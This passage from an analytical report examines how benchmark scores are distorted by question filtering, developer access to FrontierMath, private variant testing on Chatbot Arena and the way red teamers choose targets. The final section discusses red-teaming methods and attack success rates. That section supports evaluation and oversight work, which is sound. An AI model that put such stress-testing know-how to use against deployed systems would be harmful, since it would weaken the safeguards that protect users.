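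On one of the sentence sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, only slightly better than guessing. With the scores so close together, a few questions could change a model's rank. On the common-sense sets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the model used for filtering.

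Models that shared a base model with the filter did much worse. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which annotators had disagreed. A stronger filter therefore made the test harder but also made the results depend more on chance and disputed answers.

Phang and colleagues also looked at two datasets of questions that people had written to fool a model, which is closer to how Humanity's Last Exam was made. These datasets were harder for every model and seemed especially hard for the targeted models. But with only two such datasets, the researchers could not draw strong conclusions. They could refilter an existing set of questions with a different model, but a fair comparison of human-written questions would have required people to write a new set for each target.

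*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment of that kind, though the paper is mainly about training data. The researchers randomly assigned 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool a model called BERT, another tried to fool one called ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions without a model. Writers in the first two groups got a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay.

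The researchers then trained models on the different sets of questions. Models trained on the questions meant to fool a model usually did better on other tests of that kind, but worse on a varied set of 12 ordinary datasets. Such questions could still make a good test, because a question can measure a skill well without being good training material.

One of their comparisons does concern testing. BERT and another model, RoBERTa, answered about the same share of the ordinary questions exactly right, 32.5% and 32.7%. On the questions that had fooled BERT, BERT scored zero and RoBERTa 7.3%. This is the same pattern as with models A and B, but the gap is much smaller, and it disappeared when partly correct answers received credit. The two models seem to have shared most of their weaknesses.

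### Does the distortion fade?

The main argument for filtering is that it finds hard questions with less work from expert reviewers. In Humanity's Last Exam, the filter removed most of the 70,000 attempts before a reviewer had to read them. Without it, reviewers would have spent much of their time on questions that every leading model could already answer.

Defenders of this approach can also argue that the unfairness is temporary. The filter penalises the models used for screening, but a benchmark's main use is to compare later models. If the old models' mistakes are unrelated to the differences between new models, the filter makes the test harder for all the new models without changing their expected order. This depends on new models not sharing the weaknesses of older ones from the same company.

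Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly, from 8.0% for o1 to 25.3% for GPT-5. In Ansari's tests on the physics questions, before any corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3%, Claude Fable 5 47.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.0%. The filter therefore didn't produce questions that all later models would fail. But some of the rise may not come from greater ability, because GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 could use tools such as web search, and developers have had access to the public questions since the exam came out.

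The physics scores also show no lasting penalty for the companies whose models screened the questions. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot, which had no model on the panel, and it scored 47.0%, level with Claude Fable 5. On another expert-written physics benchmark in the same study, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 by 61.5% to 53.5%. If the exam still favoured companies with no model on the panel, Kimi K3 should have done better against Claude Fable 5 on the exam than on the other benchmark, but it did worse. This is only one comparison in one subject.

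Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes and so the faulty questions account for a larger share of its lost marks. When Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 41.0% to 64.9%.

The correction may have introduced a selection effect of its own. The auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed, so they could not find a faulty question if that model's answer matched the key, even if other models lost marks on it. Removing the 86 questions increased GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 from 0.3 points to 3.0. If all the models had scored zero on those questions, the lead would have grown to only 0.4. The difference between 3.0 and 0.4 amounts to about three questions, so it may be chance,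 but an audit of every model's failures would have avoided the doubt.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of simple questions that AI models sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar ones. Its authors work at Google, which also has models in the ranking.

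The filter was much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Five models answered each starting question four times, and the question passed if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If each answer had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a question would still pass 64% of the time. The researchers then wrote variations on each question and kept those on which a panel of seven models made at least one error.

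They also did more to remove faulty questions. Four people tried each starting question, and at least three had to get it right. The researchers then checked the remaining 251 groups for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers and grading errors, and removed 115. Nearly half the groups failed this check even though people had already solved the starting questions, which is further evidence that selecting questions models fail tends to pick out faulty ones.

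The cleaning seems to have worked. The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 review models' answers that had been marked wrong on the final test, and it classified only 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. An AI review is less reliable than one by experts, and Claude Fable 5.2 was also one of the models being ranked, but the contrast with the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam is still large.

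None of the 18 models in the main ranking was on the panel. Sixteen came out after question collection ended, and the other two came out in its last week. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also tested five of the panel's seven models on the finished exam, and they scored between 60% and 85%. Other models from about the same time had similar scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was on the panel, scored 60%, and its successor Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't, scored 67%. Because the filter was so weak, being on the panel didn't lower a model's score much.

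This supports the view that the distortion fades, but the panel may still have had some influence on the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had three models on it and OpenAI had one, so the questions had more chances to reflect the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models. On the main measure, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, OpenAI's models took four of the first six places, and the highest-ranked Anthropic model was ninth. One would expect this if new models share their predecessors' weaknesses. But OpenAI's models may simply be better at these tasks. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model on the panel, scored highest of the five that were tested again.

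Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions to expose models' blind spots, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday requests. They defend the benchmark by pointing out that most of the ranked models are newer than the questions, and that models did about equally well on the starting questions and the variations. The second point is weak because both kinds of question had passed a filter.

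A stronger test would be to keep a random sample of the questions the filter rejects, check their answers as carefully as the others, and give both sets to the new models. If the models ranked differently on the rejected questions, the filter would still be affecting the ranking. Humanity's Last Exam reports tens of thousands of logged attempts that failed its filter, so its organisers may already have most of the questions they would need.

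## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, where developers influence their own ranking

AI developers can influence a ranking even when other people write the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had many of the solutions before it announced a record score. The public writes the prompts on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), but some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published the score of only one.

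### A benchmark that belonged to OpenAI

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. The problems were new and unpublished, so the answers should not have been in a model's training data.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In January, a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role.

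Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

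The 50 problems were meant to be a holdout set, meaning problems or solutions that Epoch withholds from a developer that has seen the rest of the test. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised for the secrecy and said that a holdout set allowed independent checks. But Epoch wrote in its clarification that it was still finalising the set. So when OpenAI announced its record, Epoch had not yet been able to check the score on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

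### Choosing the problems and seeing them

Epoch says OpenAI provided money and technical expertise. Epoch doesn't say what the expertise involved or whether OpenAI could reject a problem, and nothing in its account suggests that OpenAI picked individual ones. OpenAI did choose to fund a test of mathematics, which is a much weaker influence than choosing the problems. Still, if it already knew that its next model would be good at mathematics, a well-known mathematics benchmark would help it more than one in, say, history.

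OpenAI certainly saw the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division. Tiers 1–3 are the original set, and Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems. Leaving out the 12 problems that Epoch has made public, OpenAI had:

| Part of the test | Statements and solutions | Statements only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 237 | 53 | 0 |
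| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 0 | 20 |

The 20 unseen problems in Tier 4 are a stricter check than problems whose solutions alone are withheld, because a company that has the statements could still pay mathematicians to solve them or train a model on similar problems.

It is harder to establish whether the access raised OpenAI's scores. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had used its access in training o3 when Meyer (2025) reported on the dispute in *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom the title quotes, wanted the company to say whether it had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly".

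Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This goes further than the verbal agreement, because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by running each new version of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score.

o3's score of 25% makes simple memorisation unlikely, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the test and a model that had memorised them should have scored far higher. A single overall score would not reveal a smaller benefit, such as one gained by using the problems to choose between versions of the model.

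### Scores on the held-out problems

A better check is to compare a model's score on the problems OpenAI had solutions to with its score on the others. Epoch has done this for three later OpenAI models, in the GPT-5.4 announcement and in two earlier ones, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*:

| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
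|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (solved in either of two runs) | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, meaning no sign that OpenAI had fitted the model to the problems it had access to.

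But the held-out problems may be easier. If the two sets were equally hard and access made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. A difference in difficulty could also hide a real advantage from access. If a rival's model scored 20% on the problems OpenAI had and 60% on the held-out ones, GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% and 55% would look suspicious, because its gap would be 10 points smaller. Epoch could make this comparison with the models it has already tested.

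On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems. Epoch says that neither of this model's gaps is statistically significant. But because only 53 problems were held out, the margin of error on the 10 points is about 15 points either way, so the result is consistent with no advantage or a large one. If access to the solutions explained the whole gap, the model would have scored 42% on Tiers 1–3 without it, instead of 50%.

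None of this settles the question for o3, which OpenAI developed earlier and may have handled differently.

### Two scores for o3

In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3. It scored about 10%, well below the 25.2% OpenAI had reported in December. The higher score had become the headline, but BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

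Epoch did not run OpenAI's December test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the difference between the two tests' results. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or let the model compute for longer on each problem. The tests also used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's case and 290 in Epoch's.

The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 right answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 180, those 45 answers alone would have given o3 a score of about 16%.

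The model had changed too. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost and everyday usefulness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3 on its own benchmark, said every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. So the drop from 25% to 10% is not evidence that OpenAI cheated, but people who used the released model did not get the performance reported in the headline score.

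### Disclosure and errors

Epoch promised in January 2025 to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states in its announcements how many problems OpenAI has. It also disclosed that xAI, another AI developer, had paid for the evaluation of xAI's model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch says it kept full editorial control, and the result was unflattering, since Grok 4 solved 2% of Tier 4.

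The benchmark also contained errors, which disclosure could not fix. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after human review, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. In its June 12, 2026 revision, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

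Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all the scores rose and the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. Exclusive access did not keep OpenAI in first place, though its models might have scored even lower without it.

The errors also make the earlier comparisons less certain. If faulty problems were more common among the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had than among the 20 held-out ones, models would have scored lower on the 28 for that reason alone.

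Errors in the answer key offer another way to look for memorisation. When the key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly will give a different answer, while a model that has memorised the key will repeat the mistake. Epoch could check whether OpenAI's models gave the old wrong answers more often than other companies' models did.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

With o3, readers could at least find the lower score. On Chatbot Arena, developers could keep their lower scores private.

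The site turns people's votes between pairs of anonymous replies into ratings, using the Bradley–Terry model. If R stands for a model's rating,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points on Chatbot Arena, A should win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties. With a 10-point lead, it should win about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at the same time and then published only their preferred variant's score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made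 one model public, which ranked second.

These counts are estimates because the site hid the variants' identities. The researchers asked each variant who had made it and looked for consistent answers. They also disclosed their own interest in the matter. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to be getting too few votes.

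### Why the best of 27 looks better than it is

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, because each variant gets different prompts and voters. Call the typical size of this error, the standard error, σ. Let Φ(z) be the chance that a rating comes out less than z standard errors above the true value, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, and let φ(z) be the density of that distribution. The chance that all 27 ratings come out below that level is Φ(z)^27, if the errors are independent. The expected value of the highest rating is then

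true rating + σ × ∫ z × 27 × φ(z) × Φ(z)^26 dz = true rating + 2.0σ

A quick calculation gives a similar answer. Each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that none of the 27 does is 0.977^27, or a little over half, so the top score is more than two standard errors too high almost half the time.

To convert this into points, suppose each variant gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known. The standard error is then about 6 points:

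| Variants tested | Expected error of the best rating | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 14 |

Adding questions to a test reduces the error from choosing among scores, but not the error from choosing the questions. Contestant A, from the start of this report, expects 50% on a fair test of 50 questions, with a standard error of nearly 6 points. If A took 27 such tests, each with new questions, and reported only the best result, it would be about 61%. With 5,000 questions in each test, the best result would be only about 51%. But if A chose the topics, the expected score would be 68% however long the test was.

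Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the advantage shrinks. If a rating is 13 points too high after 3,000 private votes and new votes count equally, the expected error falls to about 6 points after 3,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000.

### Two experiments with real variants

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Chatbot Arena twice, under different names. The two copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary chance variation. A company could still have gained four places by publishing only the higher rating.

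They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one variant to the other.

A gain of that kind would not fade as more votes came in. The company could also fairly claim to have found a better model, at least for the prompts that people enter on Chatbot Arena. But a company that submits only one model can't find out which of its variants those voters like best. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer tested several variants.

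### Who gets the voters' prompts

Private tests also give companies data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that voters send to that model. Companies whose models run on someone else's computers can use the published data and ask for 20% of the votes and prompts involving their models.

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. This is partly because the site showed some companies' models far more often. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka.

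Old prompts help a developer prepare because voters repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer can also learn what voters tend to ask about and train its model on more of it. This is a form of seeing the test early, although most of the prompts will be new.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging the replies in place of voters. The opponent was always Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. They also gave the copies MMLU, the set of academic questions mentioned earlier:

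| Training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's widely repeated gain of "up to 112%" comes from this result. The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, which is 112% of the original 23.5%. With the most Chatbot Arena data, the Cohere model only matched Llama-3.1-8B. Its MMLU score didn't improve, so the training seems to have made it better at this kind of prompt but not more capable in general.

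Most of the gain came from the first 30%, and going from 30% to 70% added only 7 points. The site publishes some of its data, so even a small developer can have some, and the advantage of having more than a rival may be much smaller than 112%. On the other hand, the researchers made little effort to get the best result from the data, and large companies probably have far more of it.

### The operator's reply

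LMArena disputed most of the paper in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

LMArena objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could raise a rating by 100 points. That figure came from a simulation, and LMArena pointed out that the researchers had chosen how widely the variants' ratings were spread. The objection is sound, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which would require quite different spreads. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table above, and said the gain would fall towards zero as new votes arrive.

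LMArena correctly said that the two ratings of the model Cohere submitted twice agreed within their margins of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which rating to publish benefits from random error within those margins.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. In 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues replied that Cohere had never tested models privately before it began these experiments. They found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing.

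LMArena said that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and had always published results only for models the public could use. But it also promised to "explicitly state" in future that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules did not make this clear.

Another dispute was mostly about definitions. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, while the researchers had reported 8.8%. The researchers' figure, now 8.9% in the paper, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

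LMArena also said that the 112% gain had nothing to do with its leaderboard, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. It is right that the figure is not a gain on Chatbot Arena. But LMArena itself published ArenaHard, and Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings, so the result is some evidence that the data would also help on Chatbot Arena. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

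### What LMArena agreed to change

In its reply, LMArena announced three preliminary plans. It would state that everyone may test several variants, mark which models it had retired, and label some new ratings "provisional". The second plan responded to Singh and colleagues' finding that LMArena had quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters. Previously, a privately tested model could join the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, counting those from before its release. Under the new plan, if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the published rating would stay provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

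The provisional label would help, but it would be removed while the score was still too high. With 2,000 votes each, the best of 27 equally good variants would start about 16 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, if the old ones still counted, it would lose the label but still be about 8 points too high. If a company tested exactly 10 such variants, the best would start about 12 points too high and never get the label.

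LMArena did not adopt the two changes that would have limited the practice most directly. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish the score of every variant a company tests, and to cap how many a company can test at once, perhaps at three. With a cap of three, the highest-scoring of three equally good variants would start about 7 points too high. If LMArena published every score, readers could see how many variants a company had tried and how far the chosen one scored above the rest.

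## Red teaming, where testers or developers choose what to attack

In red teaming, people try to make an AI system misbehave, for example by getting it to give dangerous advice or insult a group of people. They do this to find weaknesses before someone exploits them, and developers also point to the results as evidence that a model is safe. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge marks as successful.

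The attack success rate measures both the tester's skill and the model's resistance. A tester who wants a high rate has reason to attack where the model is weak, while a developer who wants a low one has reason to send testers where it is strong.

In the Rasch model from the section on exams, the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Here, ability is the tester's skill and difficulty is the attacked model's resistance. If the two are equal, the tester succeeds half the time, so a 50% success rate could come from a novice attacking a weak model or an expert attacking a strong one. Having several testers attack several models can separate skill from resistance, but only if they attack comparable targets, because a model's resistance varies by target.

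### When testers choose the targets

Suppose two equally skilled testers each succeed on 50% of easy targets and 5% of hard ones. Tester A makes 80 easy attempts and 20 hard ones, and expects 40 + 1 = 41 successes. Tester B makes 20 easy attempts and 80 hard ones, and expects 10 + 4 = 14. If both split their attempts evenly between easy and hard targets, each would expect a 27.5% success rate.

The same arithmetic can make one model look weaker than another. If A and B attacked two equally resistant models, A's model would seem almost three times as vulnerable. Even if A's model were more resistant, with only 40% of easy attempts and 4% of hard ones succeeding, A would still report a success rate of 33%, compared with B's 14%.

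Testers can drift towards easy targets without meaning to. Forecasters who skip questions have to judge in advance which ones suit them, but a tester usually sees within minutes what works. Suppose a tester stays with the same kind of target after a success and switches to the other kind after a failure. At the success rates above, the tester switches after 50% of attempts on easy targets and 95% of attempts on hard ones. In the long run, about 66% of attempts are then on easy targets, and about 34% of all attempts succeed.

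Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) warn in *STAR* that testers with open-ended instructions may favor familiar topics or easily exploited weaknesses. Rewarding testers for finding harms that are easy to identify can make this worse.

### Crowdworkers who chose their own topics

In an early example from Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on language models far weaker than today's. The workers got a short list of example topics but were free to choose their own.

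About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect what those 50 thought to try. Some workers were also much better at attacking than others. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. This pay rewarded speed more than success, and some workers reused the same wording with small changes.

Attempts to get advice on committing violence seemed to work more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. Yet hate speech and offensive language was still among the five most common labels in a sample of 1,000 conversations that reviewers labelled by topic, so the workers didn't choose topics only by what worked best. Their instructions, which were to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things," may have influenced their choices.

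This freedom probably did little to distort the comparison between models. Ganguli and colleagues assigned models to workers at random, and the workers didn't know which model they had. Workers also described their plan before each conversation, so they couldn't pick a topic based on that conversation's replies. With thousands of attacks, easy and hard topics should have been spread fairly evenly across the models. The main results also held after the researchers adjusted for each worker's ability and for how harmful the stated plan was.

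The choice of topics matters more to anyone who uses the overall success rate. Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but this figure applies only to the topics they chose. If another company's red team chose different topics, comparing the two rates would not show which company had the safer model.

The choice of judge also affected the results. Anthropic's models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger when measured by a scoring model, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had built the scoring model and trained those models to get good scores from it, so it was likely to favour them. The workers' ratings weren't fully reliable either, because reviewers who reread some of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

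### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability, which depends on three things:

1. the criteria for success, meaning which replies count as harmful
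2. the goal distribution, meaning which harmful requests are of interest and how much each one counts
3. the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can do

The goal distribution is the red-teaming version of the item pool. If Tester A's and Tester B's goals come from different distributions, 41% and 14% estimate different quantities. More attempts would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't make them comparable.

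Chouldechova and colleagues consider two rates comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each rate validly measures its own probability. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison valid.

They found a similar mismatch in a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The 89% method got 392 replies for each harmful request, from which a program picked the most promising one for the judge. The other method got a single reply. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

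1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt and 98% with 392. The term "attack success rate" is therefore misleading, because many studies use it for the share of goals that an attacker eventually achieves, not the share of attempts that succeed. It isn't always clear which of the two a study reports.

The requests can also be poor measures of harm. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% succeeded without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

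Harmless requests are the easiest targets because a good model should answer them. If two requests in ten are harmless and a model always answers those but complies with only 10% of the rest, the measured attack success rate is 28%.

Judges' mistakes can create a difference between models too. If α is the true success rate, then

expected measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures the judge counts as successes) × (1 − α)

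Suppose the true attack success rate, α, is 50% for two models. If the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks on the first model and counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% on the second and counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors make the models look different. Human judges can also differ from one another. In Weidinger and colleagues' experiment, people from the group under attack said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, while people from other groups said so in 41%.

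Chouldechova and colleagues apply these conditions to comparisons between rates calculated from red-teaming results, not to all red teaming. A tester who gets a model to reveal something dangerous has found a real weakness, regardless of how they chose that target.

### When developers set the scope

When testers fail to break a model, the result is harder to interpret, because it shows only that those testers did not succeed against the targets they tried. If a developer excluded the easy targets in the earlier example, both testers would report 5% instead of 27.5% without having done anything wrong.

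A developer can have good reasons for excluding a topic. It may already know that the model is weak there and be working on a fix, so more attacks would waste the testers' time. But a reader who sees only the 5% can't tell whether the developer had a reason like this or was avoiding bad news.

Limits on time and access have a similar effect. If each attempt on a target has a 1% chance of success, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a tester who makes 400 has about a 98% chance. So a published rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports which topics were in scope, which version of the model the testers had and how many attempts they could make.

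Outside auditors could reduce the developer's influence. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by December 31 to "monitor model safety," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal safety controls in place by January 31, 2027.

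The deadlines put into practice an accord that the companies signed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls, an internal team checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee oversees all of this. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and keep models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways.

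The published terms do not settle whether the auditors may choose their own tests. Even if they may, their job under the accord is to assess the company's controls. A company could have excellent controls against misuse in biology and none against a danger that the accord doesn't list, and its auditor could truthfully report that every control worked. An auditor with a broader assignment might look for dangers that have no controls, and the accord doesn't prevent a company from agreeing to such an assignment.

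The companies also have a large say in the standard they will be held to, because they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Apart from scope, access also limits which tests an outsider can run. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. After Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman had said OpenAI would embed evaluators with the same access as employees. An evaluator with that much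 access could follow up on something unexpected, while one with less would have to ask the company for whatever the next test required.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

### Assigning the targets

Organisers can prevent drift by telling testers what to attack. Some public bounty programs, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, give every tester the same fixed list of questions that the model should refuse to answer. If the number of attempts is also the same, results can be compared directly between testers and between versions of a model.

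But a fixed list gives its author a lot of influence, especially if the prize requires success on every question. A tester with an independent 90% chance of succeeding on each of ten questions has about a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten. If the developer replaces one of them with a question on which the tester has a 5% chance, the chance of winning the prize falls to about 2%. A developer could also fix the model's answers to the listed questions without making the model safer in general.

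STAR, a method developed at Google, spreads testers over many targets instead. For each conversation, software fills in a template with a randomly chosen rule for the tester to make the model break, a level of aggression and a kind of use to imitate, such as a search for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also adds a demographic group. The tester still chooses the topic, but has to commit to it before starting.

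Weidinger and colleagues tried this with 225 testers, who held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. The team spread the attacks fairly evenly over the demographic groups, except for a few for which it couldn't recruit enough people. The model was not significantly worse about any one race or gender, but it produced stereotypes more readily about some combinations, particularly some groups of non-white women. Uneven testing could have missed this difference.

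Random assignment needs a lot of data to find such patterns. Ten rules and ten groups make 100 combinations, and adding three levels of aggression makes 300. If researchers want a reliable rate for every combination, each added factor multiplies the number of conversations they need. Testers can also keep only a limited number of instructions in mind, and STAR used at most five.

The researchers then compared samples from STAR with three other sets of conversations: Anthropic's 2022 attacks, attacks from an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They used software to sort all of these into 20 themes. The shares below come from their counts:

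| Conversations | Most common theme | Share in the set's three most common themes | Share in two themes: advice, and images or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias | 56% | 1% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Help with malicious acts | 52% | 1% |
| DEF CON | AI training and refusals | 43% | 1% |
| Flagged by users | Advice and recommendations | 55% | 44% |

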